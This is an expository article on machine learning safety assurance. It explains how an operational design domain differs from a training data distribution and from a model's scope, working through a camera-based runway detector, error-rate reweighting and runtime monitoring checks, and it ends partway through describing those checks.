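# Operational domain and training data distribution in machine learning assurance

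## What an assurance claim says about conditions and about data

Assurance in engineering means giving good reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. When a system contains machine learning, part of its behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and an assurance claim about it depends on two descriptions. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The training data distribution describes how often different inputs occurred in the examples from which the system learned. Engineers and researchers often substitute one description for the other, and the resulting claim can be wrong even if they tested the system honestly.

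### Why the claim names an environment

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard, bases assurance on a claim and the argument and evidence that support it. Safety engineers gather these in a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure for project teams, gives a typical definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The evidence can include test results, analysis, records of earlier use and expert judgement.

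The environment belongs in the definition because hardly anything is safe everywhere. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, give the example of equipment that is safe within a certain temperature range, with limits on its use in high humidity. Engineers choose parts that work in that range. A simple sensor shows when the temperature is outside it, and a human operator, who understands the surroundings in roughly the way the designers did, can notice trouble and step in. Without the range, nobody could tell which failures count against the safety claim. Users also need to know the limits. When a project goes ahead with restrictions on use, the Ministry expects the responsible official to consider how users will learn of them and how anyone will enforce them.

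Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the same arrangement for systems that contain machine learning. Developers start from the whole system's safety requirements, work out what each learned component must do to meet them, and then check the component for the specified environment. The resulting claims cover only the operational design domain (ODD), and nobody may assume that the guarantees still apply outside it.

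The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) used the term "driving mode". In September 2016, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* made ODD the preferred term for many of those uses, defining it as the specific conditions that a driving automation system is designed for, such as daylight only or speeds under 25 mph. That same month, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* asked manufacturers to define an ODD for each automated system by road type, location, speed range, lighting, weather and any other constraint.

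Aviation has since adopted the term, though the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reserves "operational domain" for the whole system and "ODD" for the part that contains the learned model. Here, "domain" refers to either when the difference does not matter.

### How a model gets its behaviour from examples

A reviewer can trace a conventional program's behavior to the line of code responsible, but a learned model has no such line. It begins as a general formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. For a model that finds runways in photographs, the input is the image's grid of pixel values, and the output is a rectangle around the runway with a confidence score.

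Developers collect images and label each one with the correct rectangle. A training algorithm runs the model on an image, measures how far the model's rectangle is from the correct one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for thousands of images, usually using each one many times.

Training usually reduces the average error over the training images. If a tenth of the images show a runway surrounded by desert, those images supply a tenth of the terms in the average. If only three in ten thousand do, the model can get desert runways quite wrong with almost no effect on the average. The training algorithm does not receive a list of the conditions in which the model should work, so those conditions affect the model only through the images the developers chose and their proportions.

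A good score on the training images proves little, since a model with enough parameters can more or less memorise them. Developers therefore divide their data. They use the training data to set the parameters, and the validation data to compare candidate models and decide when to stop training. (Systems engineers also use "validation" in a different sense, to mean checking that they have built the right system.) Because developers pick the model that did best on the validation data, its score there tends to overstate its performance, so they keep a third set, the test data, for the final evaluation. Hodge and colleagues make this separation central to the assurance process. In their process, only the training set is available while the model learns, and testers independent of the development team check the finished model before deployment.

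Keeping test data separate from training data protects against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not against a choice that affected all the data in the same way. If a developer photographs runways only in summer and then splits the photographs at random, the training and test sets will both lack snow, and the test score will not reveal this.

### A runway detector and its two descriptions

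A camera-based runway detector for landing is a useful example because researchers have published both its domain and its data in unusual detail. Aircraft can already land automatically, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) note in *LARD* that the existing equipment is expensive and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway. A camera on the aircraft's nose and a learned model could share that task with the pilot. In the usual design, the model first finds the runway in the image, a second stage picks out features such as its four corners, and a final step calculates the aircraft's position from them.

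Ducoffe and colleagues first stated the conditions. The runway has painted stripes at its threshold, which engineers call the piano. It is fully visible in the image, and the aircraft is lined up with only one runway, even if another is in view. The image shows clear daylight, without clouds or rain. They then used six numbers to define where the aircraft may be and how it may be tilted.

| Parameter | Meaning | Permitted range |
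|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the aiming point on the runway, measured along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | Slope of the path down to the aiming point | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Deviation to the left or right of the centreline, seen from the aiming point | 4° either way |
| Yaw | Direction of the nose relative to the runway | 10° either way |
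| Pitch | Nose down or level | 8° down to level |
| Roll | Bank to the left or right | 10° either way |

Anyone can check whether a particular approach fits this description. An approach at noon in clear weather, two nautical miles out on a 3° slope, is inside the domain if the remaining conditions also hold, but the same approach at midnight is outside it. The number of aircraft that fly at noon does not affect either result.

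The training set contains 14,433 synthetic images, all generated with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite imagery. They show 32 runways at 16 airports, with about 451 images per runway, so each runway makes up roughly 3 per cent of the set regardless of how many aircraft land on it in a year. Ducoffe and colleagues placed the simulated aircraft by adding random noise to the centre of each permitted range, which would concentrate the images around a textbook approach and leave fewer towards the edges of the ranges. The set also contains few images in which the runway looks large, and they warn that this may bias the learning for the last moments of the approach, when the aircraft is close.

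The test set holds 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports, and 103 frames from videos of real landings. Real photographs therefore make up about 4 per cent of the test images and none of the training images. None of these proportions follows from the table of permitted ranges, so someone with the same table and a different budget would have built a different dataset. Google does not disclose how its tool stitches and adapts the satellite pictures, and Ducoffe and colleagues accept that this processing could leave artificial traces in the data.

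### What "works within its domain" could mean

Suppose a developer tests the detector and reports that it works within its domain. This claim may be about the listed conditions, meaning that for any approach that satisfies them, the detector finds the runway, or at least misses it no more often than some agreed rate. It may instead be about the data, meaning that on images mixed in the same proportions as the test set, the detector finds the runway in, say, 99 cases out of 100.

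A pilot would presumably read the sentence as a claim about the listed conditions, but the test result directly covers only the pile of images. This gap could be harmless, but suppose the missed images, one in every hundred, are exactly those with snow on the ground beside the runway. The domain allows snow on the ground as long as the markings and the sky are clear. A crew based at a northern airport would then have a detector that fails on every winter landing, even though the 99 per cent figure correctly reports the test result.

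The newest version of the runway data shows how easily the two readings run together even among careful people. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, criticise the 2023 dataset on two counts: its method of sampling images led to unrealistic landings, and it covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. They present both repairs as refinements of the ODD. The restriction to single-runway airports does belong there, since it is a condition that an airport either meets or fails. How densely to sample each part of the approach is a decision about the data, and one could change it completely without touching a single permitted range. (They altered the ranges as well, so part of the repair for unrealistic landings really was a repair of the domain.)

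Their sampling plan divides the approach into three segments, from 6,000 to 4,500 metres before the threshold, from 4,500 to 2,500, and from 2,500 to 280. It draws ten random positions in each segment for every runway, so each segment contributes a third of the planned images. An aircraft flying at a steady speed would spend about 26 per cent of the approach in the farthest segment and 39 per cent in the nearest. Both mixes of distances are inside the domain, but a detector that does better at one distance than at another would get a different average score on each.

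One experiment held the stated conditions fixed while the images changed. It used five tools to produce pictures from the same set of aircraft positions: three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. About 110,000 pictures remained after faulty ones were discarded. Roughly half of the airports were reserved for testing, so that no model was tested on a runway it had been trained on. Several detectors of identical design were then trained on different selections of the remaining pictures. The detector trained only on X-Plane pictures did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on those from the other four tools. The detector trained on pictures from all five had the best average performance.

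Distance, angle, daylight and runway markings cannot explain that drop, because the plan for them was the same for every tool. The images differed in texture, lighting and how each tool renders the ground, none of which the domain description mentions. The X-Plane detector could fairly be said to work within its domain when tested on X-Plane images, but not when tested on Bing Maps images of the same approaches. A camera on a real aircraft would be a sixth source of images, and the domain description does not indicate which of the five it would most resemble.

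## How a set of conditions differs from a distribution of data

A domain is a set, so any situation is either in it or not. A training distribution is a probability distribution, which assigns a frequency to each outcome or group of outcomes. The domain also consists of conditions, such as noon in clear air two nautical miles from the runway, while the training distribution covers the images the detector learns from.

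### The domain as a set

Standards usually define operating domains in prose. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, replaces the prose with sets. The starting point is a list of attributes and their possible values. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural, a pedestrian is either present or absent, and speed is a number. A condition gives one value to every attribute, and the space of conditions, $C$, contains every combination of values. Road type and pedestrians alone give 3 × 2 = 6 conditions, and adding speed makes the number infinite. (Shakeri calls this whole space the "operational domain". Here the term keeps its narrower meaning.)

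A specification picks out part of the space with a finite list of statements. Shakeri's example vehicle may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only below 60 km/h. Its domain $D$ contains every condition that makes all the statements true:

$$D = \{c \in C : \text{every statement in the specification is true of } c\}$$

Each statement is either true or false, so a situation is either inside $D$ or outside it. A car on an empty motorway is inside at 59 km/h and outside at 61 km/h. Writing the domain as a set requires someone to decide whether exactly 60 km/h is included. Shakeri's prose version permits speeds "up to" 60, while the formal version requires less than 60.

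A specification also needs a rule for attributes it never mentions. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, the system may operate at every value of such an attribute. Under this rule, the runway detector's domain includes snow-covered ground.

The permitted region need not include every combination of values within a set of ranges. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the example of a flight envelope, which is the set of altitudes and Mach numbers (speed relative to the speed of sound) at which an aircraft should work in combination. For a component used during take-off, they allow Mach numbers from 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. An aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet is within both ranges, but they exclude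 this combination because no airport has a runway that high.

One situation is enough to check membership, whereas estimating a frequency takes many.

### Conditions and images

The model receives a member of the input space $X$, not a condition. For a camera, $X$ is the set of all images of a certain size. If the camera has a million pixels and 256 grey levels, $X$ contains $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ images, nearly all of which would look like static.

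One condition can produce many different images, and $p(x \mid c)$ denotes how likely image $x$ is when condition $c$ holds. Even when every parameter in the runway detector's table is fixed, at noon in clear air, the image still varies with the airport, the season, the shadows and the camera noise. Adding parameters would reduce this variation but not remove it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that nobody can specify images in detail at the pixel level because the combinations are practically infinite. They suggest recording in varied real-world situations so that the data include details nobody thought to list.

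One image can also fit several conditions. A runway 45 metres wide at a distance of 4.5 km has the same outline as a runway 60 metres wide at 6 km, if both are seen along the same slope and their lengths are in the same proportion. Only the nearer runway is within the detector's 5.6 km limit, so a person who has only the image may be unable to tell whether it comes from inside the domain.

Inputs much simpler than images have the same problem. Kaakai and colleagues describe a model that receives only altitude and Mach number. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. If the domain description omits air temperature, a take-off on a hot day can produce the same altitude and Mach number as a slower take-off in cooler air, and the model will respond as if it were the cooler one. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data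 that fit the stated parameters but that a better description would have excluded. They warn that monitoring in operation may not catch such data, because the parameter that would reveal them is missing.

### The training distribution, the operational distribution and the dataset

The training distribution, $P$, is the probability distribution that developers assume their training data came from. The operational distribution, $Q$, is the distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. Strictly, each covers pairs $(x, y)$ of an image and its correct answer, but for the images alone, $P$ breaks into two parts:

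$$P(x) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, p(x \mid c)$$

The first part, $P(c)$, is how often each condition occurs, and the second is what the camera produces under that condition. For continuous parameters such as distance, an integral replaces the sum. The support of $P$ is the region to which it gives some probability.

The dataset is a finite list of files, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, and is neither $P$ nor $Q$. Developers who generate synthetic images know part of $P$ exactly, because they write the rule that places the aircraft. If they instead collect video from whatever flights were available, $P$ is an idealisation that nobody can look up.

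Abrecht and colleagues draw two distinctions. The first is between a distribution over described conditions, which they call the ODD distribution, and a distribution over sensor data such as pixels. The second is between a population, meaning everything that occurs in the target environment, and a sample from it. The distinctions are independent, so they give four combinations, shown here for the runway detector.

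| | Population | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Described conditions** | How often each mix of distance, light and weather occurs across all landings in service | The mix of distance, light and weather in the landings that the developers recorded |
| **Sensor data** | How likely each image is to come from the nose camera in service | The image files in the training, validation and test sets |

Engineers reason about the first row, since requirements and safety analyses concern weather, roads and traffic. The learning algorithm has access only to the bottom right-hand cell. Anyone arguing from that cell to the top left-hand one has to justify two steps, from files to the population of images and from images to conditions. Abrecht and colleagues warn that the way people collected the sample may also make it differ systematically from the population, and collecting more files in the same way would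 not fix that.

The phrase "ODD distribution" could cause confusion because an ODD is a set of conditions, not a distribution. Here it means $Q(c)$, the frequency of each condition in operation.

The first distinction also separates two ways data can change. When electric scooters appeared on the roads, the mix of road users changed, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained before then to label many riders as pedestrians. An ageing camera changes the images while the road users stay the same. The experiment with five image tools and a single set of aircraft positions was an example of the second kind of change, because $P(c)$ stayed fixed for the planned parameters while $p(x \mid c)$ differed from tool to tool.

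$P$ and $Q$ can differ by design. Safety engineers rate a risk by its exposure (how often it arises) and its severity, while standard training gives every image the same weight. Abrecht and colleagues note that developers can compensate by including extra examples of the severe cases, which makes those cases more common in the dataset than in operation.

### One domain and two error rates

Take a runway detector whose domain includes both day and night, unlike the published one. Suppose that it misses the runway in 0.5% of day images and 8% of night images, and that 95% of the images in the developer's data show daylight. Its average error on those data is

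$$0.95 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 8\% = 0.875\%$$

A cargo operator buys the detector and lands at night 60% of the time. For that operator the average is

$$0.40 \times 0.5\% + 0.60 \times 8\% = 5.0\%$$

At one image per landing, the developer's figure implies about 88 missed runways in 10,000 landings, but the operator should expect 500. The operator has stayed inside the domain throughout, and the detector is no worse by day or by night than it was in the test, so the gap comes only from the change in the proportions of day and night images.

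If the night share is $r$, the average error is $(0.5 + 7.5r)\%$. The domain permits any $r$ from 0 to 1, so someone who knows the domain and both error rates, but not the timetable, can only say that the average is between 0.5% and 8%.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a similar example with a classifier of pet photographs that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. If the supplier has promised 90% for use in Germany, the second tester will reject a classifier that meets the promise.

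### Reweighting the test results

The developer can correct the average without collecting more images, provided the test set has enough night images. To do this, the developer weights each result by its condition's share of operations divided by that condition's share of the test data. Night makes up 60% of the operator's landings and 5% of the test data, so each night image gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Each day image gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42.

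Suppose the test set has 20,000 images.

| | Images | Misses | Weight | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 19,000 | 95 | 0.42 | 40 |
| Night | 1,000 | 80 | 12 | 960 |
| Total | 20,000 | 175 | | 1,000 |

Without weights, 175 misses in 20,000 images give 0.875%. With weights, 1,000 in 20,000 give 5.0%, the operator's figure.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Loss* is the penalty for one output, here 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Written for images instead of conditions, the average loss under $Q$ is

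$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\text{loss}(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\text{loss}(x)$$

so an average over data from $P$, with each term multiplied by $Q(x)/P(x)$, estimates the average over $Q$. Developers can apply the same weights during training. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) states the result for that case: the weighted training objective becomes an unbiased estimate of the expected loss in the target environment.

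The version for images relies on an assumption called covariate shift, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The distribution of inputs changes ($P(x) \neq Q(x)$), but the correct answer for any given input does not ($P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images become darker and lose contrast, but the correct label for an image of a runway is still "runway".

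The assumption can fail when one image fits several conditions. This happens with the two runways that have the same outline when a model must estimate distance from the image alone. If most runways in the training data are 45 metres wide, the best estimate is about 4.5 km. For an operator whose airports mostly have 60-metre runways, the best estimate from the same image is about 6 km. The different mix of runways changes both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$, and weighting by image cannot correct the change in $P(y \mid x)$. A model that only draws a rectangle around the runway does not have this problem, because the rectangle is the same in both cases.

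Weighting by condition has a different weakness, which is that it assumes the operator's nights resemble those in the test set. Suppose the 8% error rate at night comes from an equal mix of airports in lit cities, at 4%, and airports in dark country, at 12%. An operator that flies only to the dark ones will have an error rate of 0.40 × 0.5% + 0.60 × 12% = 7.4%, but weighting by day and night alone will still give 5.0%. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and adds that statistically any approximation of the population is better than none. That seems too generous, since the tester with 900 dogs also had an approximation of the population, and it was off by nearly five percentage points.

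### When the data contain no night images

Reweighting also makes the estimate less stable. If the 1,000 night images had by chance produced 90 misses instead of 80, the unweighted error would rise from 0.875% to 0.925%, but the weighted error would rise from 5.0% to 5.6%. With only 10 night images among the 20,000, each would need a weight of 1,200, and a single night miss would raise the estimate from 0.2% to 6.2%. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) gives a finite average of the squared weights as the general condition for an error guarantee, and notes that real problems often fail to meet it. One remedy in the *Short Survey* is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the estimate more stable, but the result is no longer exactly the operator's average.

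With no night images at all, the weight would be 0.60 / 0, which is undefined. Day landings would contribute 0.40 × 0.5% = 0.2 percentage points to the operator's error, and night landings would contribute 0.60 times an unknown error rate. The total could be anywhere from 0.2%, if the detector never failed at night, to 60.2%, if it always did. Narrowing that range would take night images, or some separate reason to believe that the detector performs similarly at night and by day.

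The requirement is that the support of the training distribution covers that of the operational one, meaning $P(x) > 0$ wherever $Q(x) > 0$. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) lists four ways in which the supports can relate. They may match, the training support may be wider, the operational support may be wider, or they may overlap only in part. Ordinary importance weighting suits the first two cases. For the other two, the paper's method splits the operational support into the part that training covered and the part it did not. It can handle the uncovered part because it has validation data from that part of the target environment.

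This comparison is between the supports of $P$ and $Q$, and the domain $D$ is distinct from both. If an operator never lands at night, the support of $Q$ excludes night landings, even if the domain permits them. If that operator later adds a night route, $Q$ will include conditions that were always in the domain but that the data may never have covered.

### Conditions that are missing by chance

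A condition can have some probability under $P$ and still be absent from the dataset. Suppose it occurs once in 10,000 images, and a developer draws 10,000 images independently. Each draw misses the condition with probability 0.9999, so the chance that all of them do is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

If a condition appears in 1 of every 10,000 images, a random sample of 10,000 images will contain one example on average, but more than a third of such samples will contain none. If the domain includes 100 conditions this rare, about 37 of them will be missing on average. To bring the chance of missing any given one below 5%, the developer needs about 30,000 images, and even then may have only a handful of examples of it.

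The calculation assumes independent draws, but camera data are rarely independent. Ten thousand frames from 50 landings give only 50 chances to record the weather. If a certain kind of ground fog occurs on one landing in 10,000, there is a 99.5% probability that none of the 50 landings has it.

A gap in the data therefore has two possible causes, and the developers cannot tell from the files alone which one applies. If they could have encountered the fog on their flights but happened not to, they will eventually record it by making more flights of the same kind. If they recorded only in summer at airports where such fog never forms, they will never record it under the same plan, however many flights they add.

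Even if the detector fails every time in such fog, the average error rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Abrecht and colleagues observe that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a common and milder one. (An assurance argument can instead bound the error separately for each condition cell.)

### What a generalisation bound assumes

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the data at hand. Hoeffding's inequality gives one of the simplest. Fix a model, test it on $n$ images drawn independently from $P$, and count the fraction it gets wrong. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

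$$\text{error under } P \;\le\; \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The 20,000 test images and a $\delta$ of 5% give an allowance of about 0.87 percentage points. The developer who measured 0.875% can therefore report an error below about 1.75% with 95% confidence. (For an error measured on the training images themselves the allowance has to be larger, because training chose the model to suit those images. If the developer picked it from $M$ fixed candidates, $\ln(M/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$, and bounds for neural networks use more elaborate measures of how flexible the model is.)

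The cargo operator still sees an error rate of 5.0%, almost three times the developer's limit. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the error under $P$, because the operator's images come from $Q$. The theorem assumes that every image, in the test and afterwards, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption and note that developers often make it for run-time data as well as for training and test data.

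The bound is weaker still for parts of the domain with no probability under $P$. Two detectors could give identical outputs on every day image, even if one is perfect at night and the other misses every runway in the dark. If $P$ contains only day images, the detectors have the same error under $P$, the same test results and the same bound, for any $n$. Night images have zero weight in the error under $P$, so more test images only tighten the bound on daytime error. The bound also does not identify the model scope, which is the set of images on which the trained detector gives an acceptable output.

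In its machine learning guidance, EASA therefore treats complete and representative datasets as prerequisites for deriving such bounds. It describes representative data as independent samples drawn "according to the right distribution". A domain description that is only a set of conditions does not specify which distribution that is.

### Domain descriptions that include frequencies

Some domain descriptions contain more than a set of conditions. Kaakai and colleagues describe an aviation domain through its parameters, their permitted ranges and, "when relevant, distributions of occurrences over particular time intervals". A description that includes such distributions contains at least part of $Q(c)$ as well as $D$.

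Wiesbrock makes the frequencies compulsory. His proposal for testing automated trains begins with an ontology, a formal list of the things that can appear in the domain, with their properties and relations. The ontology divides all situations into classes, much as a list of attributes does, and Wiesbrock assigns a probability to every class. For the pet classifier, three in seven animals are dogs. If a third of the dogs are black, the class of black dogs has probability 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

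A railway has too many combinations of track, signals and weather for anyone to fill in such a table by hand. Instead, the modeller supplies the overall frequency of each property and describes how some properties depend on others. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits this information. Testers can use it to draw cases in realistic proportions and calculate how many they need for a given accuracy target.

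The contrast between domain and distribution is less sharp for descriptions of this sort, because an engineer could calculate the operator's 5.0% directly from the frequencies and the error rate for each class. But the frequencies are for described conditions, so the description still does not specify which images each condition produces. The frequencies are also meant to match operation, and the training data may follow quite different proportions. The set of conditions also remains distinct from their frequencies, because a condition with a probability of one in 10,000 belongs to the domain as much as any other.

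Frequencies also go out of date when operations change, even if the permitted ranges stay the same. A passenger airline and the cargo operator could fly the same aircraft under the same permitted conditions, but each would need its own probability for night. If the cargo operator moved half its flights to the morning, its probabilities would be wrong, although the permitted conditions had not changed.

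## Inside the domain, inside the distribution, and handled correctly by the model

The model scope is the set of inputs on which a particular trained model gives an acceptable output. It can differ from both the operational domain and the training distribution. A runway detector can fail on an ordinary image taken in permitted conditions, and it can succeed on a strange one taken in conditions that its designers ruled out. A pilot therefore can't be sure that the detector's next output will be right just because the image falls inside both the domain and the distribution.

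### The inputs that one model gets right

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

$$S_f = \{x \in X : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

$\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. The scope has a subscript because it is specific to one model. Two detectors trained on the same images, but from different random initial parameter values, will usually fail on different images, so they share a domain and a training distribution but not a scope. A model's scope may also exclude some of its training images. One image classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training photographs.

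An exact match is too strict for a detector that draws rectangles, since hardly any predicted rectangle matches the label to the last pixel. Engineers instead set a pass mark, usually on intersection over union, which is the area the two rectangles share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the predicted rectangle is the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left. The two share 0.75 of a rectangle and together cover 1.25, so the ratio is 0.6. That passes at the common mark of 0.5 but fails at 0.7, so raising the mark shrinks the model's scope even though the model itself has not changed. The effect can be large. One of the detectors that Bougacha and colleagues trained had an average precision (a standard score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed runways and false ones) of 0.97 at a mark of 0.5, but only 0.81 at 0.75.

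The definition of a correct output can also depend on the domain. At an airport with several runways, the detector's task is to find those whose approach cone contains the aircraft and ignore the others. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector with only the permitted runways as targets. They then tested it on images that also showed 8,178 runways just outside the domain, where at least one parameter exceeded its range but stayed within twice the limit. The detector found 4,632 of them, or 57%. Under the strict score, each of these detections is a false alarm, even though it contains a real runway. They also introduced a more lenient score that can accept these detections. Whether detecting a runway just outside the domain is correct therefore depends on whether the task is to find all runways or only permitted ones.

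Nobody can write out a model's scope in full, because that would require the true answer for every possible input. Testers learn about it only from labelled samples. The domain, however, is a written decision that is easy to revise. The 2023 runway domain let the aircraft's nose point up to 10° away from the runway heading, while the 2026 revision allows 24° at long range. An image taken 5 km out with the nose 15° off therefore moved from outside the domain to inside it, although neither the image nor any existing detector changed.

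### Eight combinations

The domain is defined by conditions and the model processes images, so comparing the sets requires treating each case as an image together with the conditions in which it was taken. A training distribution gives frequencies but no cut-off, so someone also has to choose how closely an image must resemble the training images to count as in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues show how arbitrary this cut-off can be by brightening photographs in steps. The classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but the photographs don't clearly stop being in-distribution at any step. In their view, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

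An input can be inside or outside the domain, inside or outside the training distribution, and handled correctly or incorrectly by the model, which gives eight combinations. Suppose a runway detector has the 2023 domain, which limits the aircraft's position and requires clear daylight. Its training images contain no snow, but some show approaches with the nose more than 10° off the runway heading.

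| In the domain? | In-distribution? | Correct output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A noon approach in clear air, two nautical miles out, and the rectangle fits the runway |
| Yes | Yes | No | A similar approach, but the detector picks out a parallel taxiway |
| Yes | No | Yes | Snow lies beside the runway, and the detector still finds the dark strip |
| Yes | No | No | Snow lies beside the runway, and the detector stops at a ploughed access road |
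| No | Yes | Yes | The nose points 12° off the heading, as in some training images, and the rectangle fits |
| No | Yes | No | The nose points 12° off the heading, and the rectangle cuts off the far end |
| No | No | Yes | Thin fog hangs over the field, and the detector finds the runway through it |
| No | No | No | Dense fog hides the runway, and the detector finds nothing |

The taxiway mistake is what Guérin and colleagues call an in-distribution error. The domain permitted the conditions and the training data included many similar images, so nobody would have predicted the mistake from a better domain description or a search for missing conditions.

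The thin fog is the opposite case, because the detector got the foggy image right even though nobody had grounds to expect it to. Hodge and colleagues point out that an autonomous system can operate safely in an unknown situation, and they criticise studies that treat "in-distribution" as safe and "out-of-distribution" as unsafe. But they add that a safety case assumes the system is in its intended domain, so it cannot guarantee anything about successes outside that domain.

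### Two ways of drawing the sets

Hodge and colleagues draw the sets as nested regions and use a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe as their example. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter. It contains the domain, C, which contains M, the part that the model has learned. M has holes, labelled B. A Chinese traffic sign is outside C. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images may be inside C but outside M. A sign is in B if the model failed to learn it because the developers tuned the training settings for the best overall score.

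The rare sign shows that M is not the support of the training distribution. The sign occurs in the training images, so it has some probability under that distribution, but Hodge and colleagues place it outside M because the model may not have learned it. They also count the holes in B as out-of-distribution with respect to the model, although Guérin and colleagues would call many of the same failures in-distribution errors. The diagram has no separate region for model scope, which is M without the holes.

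This is a good way to sort failures by cause, since it separates those due to too little data from those due to poor learning. It cannot be used to test whether unfamiliar inputs lead to errors, because the answer is built into the definition of M. It also has no category for inputs outside the domain that the model handles correctly. For example, a Chinese stop sign is a red octagon, much like a European one, and the car might well read it correctly.

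*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) represents each of the three sets as a region. The domain is the largest and contains both the in-distribution region and the model scope, which only partly overlap. This leaves separate regions for in-distribution images the model gets wrong and unfamiliar images it gets right.

Dario and colleagues say that, in theory, the domain and the distribution are unrelated, and that some in-distribution inputs might be outside the domain. They nest the distribution inside the domain because developers generally collect training data to represent a domain written beforehand, as safety authorities recommend. They also leave out successes outside the domain, on the grounds that nobody should feed such images to the model. These two choices remove three of the eight combinations: in-distribution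 images outside the domain, whether handled correctly or not, and out-of-distribution images outside the domain that the model handles correctly. Their experiment can be used to check how much this leaves out.

### A detector tested against all three sets

The experiment uses the domain that *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines for LARD, the 2023 runway dataset. Dario and colleagues restate its four conditions: distinctive runway markings, a fully visible runway, clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather, and an aircraft inside the landing cone of exactly one runway. The cone is defined by the same six ranges of position and tilt that were published with the dataset.

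Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic training images and found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside the cone. More than a third were therefore outside the domain that researchers had published with the dataset. The published training set has 14,433 images, and the difference is probably the images of five runways that Ducoffe and colleagues reserved for comparing synthetic images with real ones.

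Dario and colleagues take this to show how hard it is to work with a single definition of the domain, but the cause may be more mundane. The simulation placed the aircraft using Gaussian noise, which has no cut-off, so some values will fall outside the ranges. If each of the six values independently stayed within its range 93% of the time, all six would do so in only $0.93^6 \approx 65\%$ of images.

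Dario and colleagues deleted the 4,344 images outside the cone before training, so the training conditions in their experiment are inside it. A model trained on the dataset as published would have had a training distribution that extended well beyond the domain.

Dario and colleagues divided the remaining images by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. They fine-tuned YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained object detector, for 20 passes through the data. They then tested it on 2,212 images of 79 new runways, with one runway in each image, and did not filter these images by the cone. The test images were also all synthetic, because the researchers left out the real landing footage to avoid adapting the model to it. They set the overlap threshold at 0.7 and counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew any false rectangle.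 The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

They then ran three automatic checks, one for each set:

- The domain check compares the aircraft's recorded position and tilt with the cone. It does not test the other three conditions.
- The distribution check measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and quantity of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
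- The model-scope check looks at the values inside the network just before its output. It rejects an image if they fall outside the ranges that the network produced for correct detections in training.

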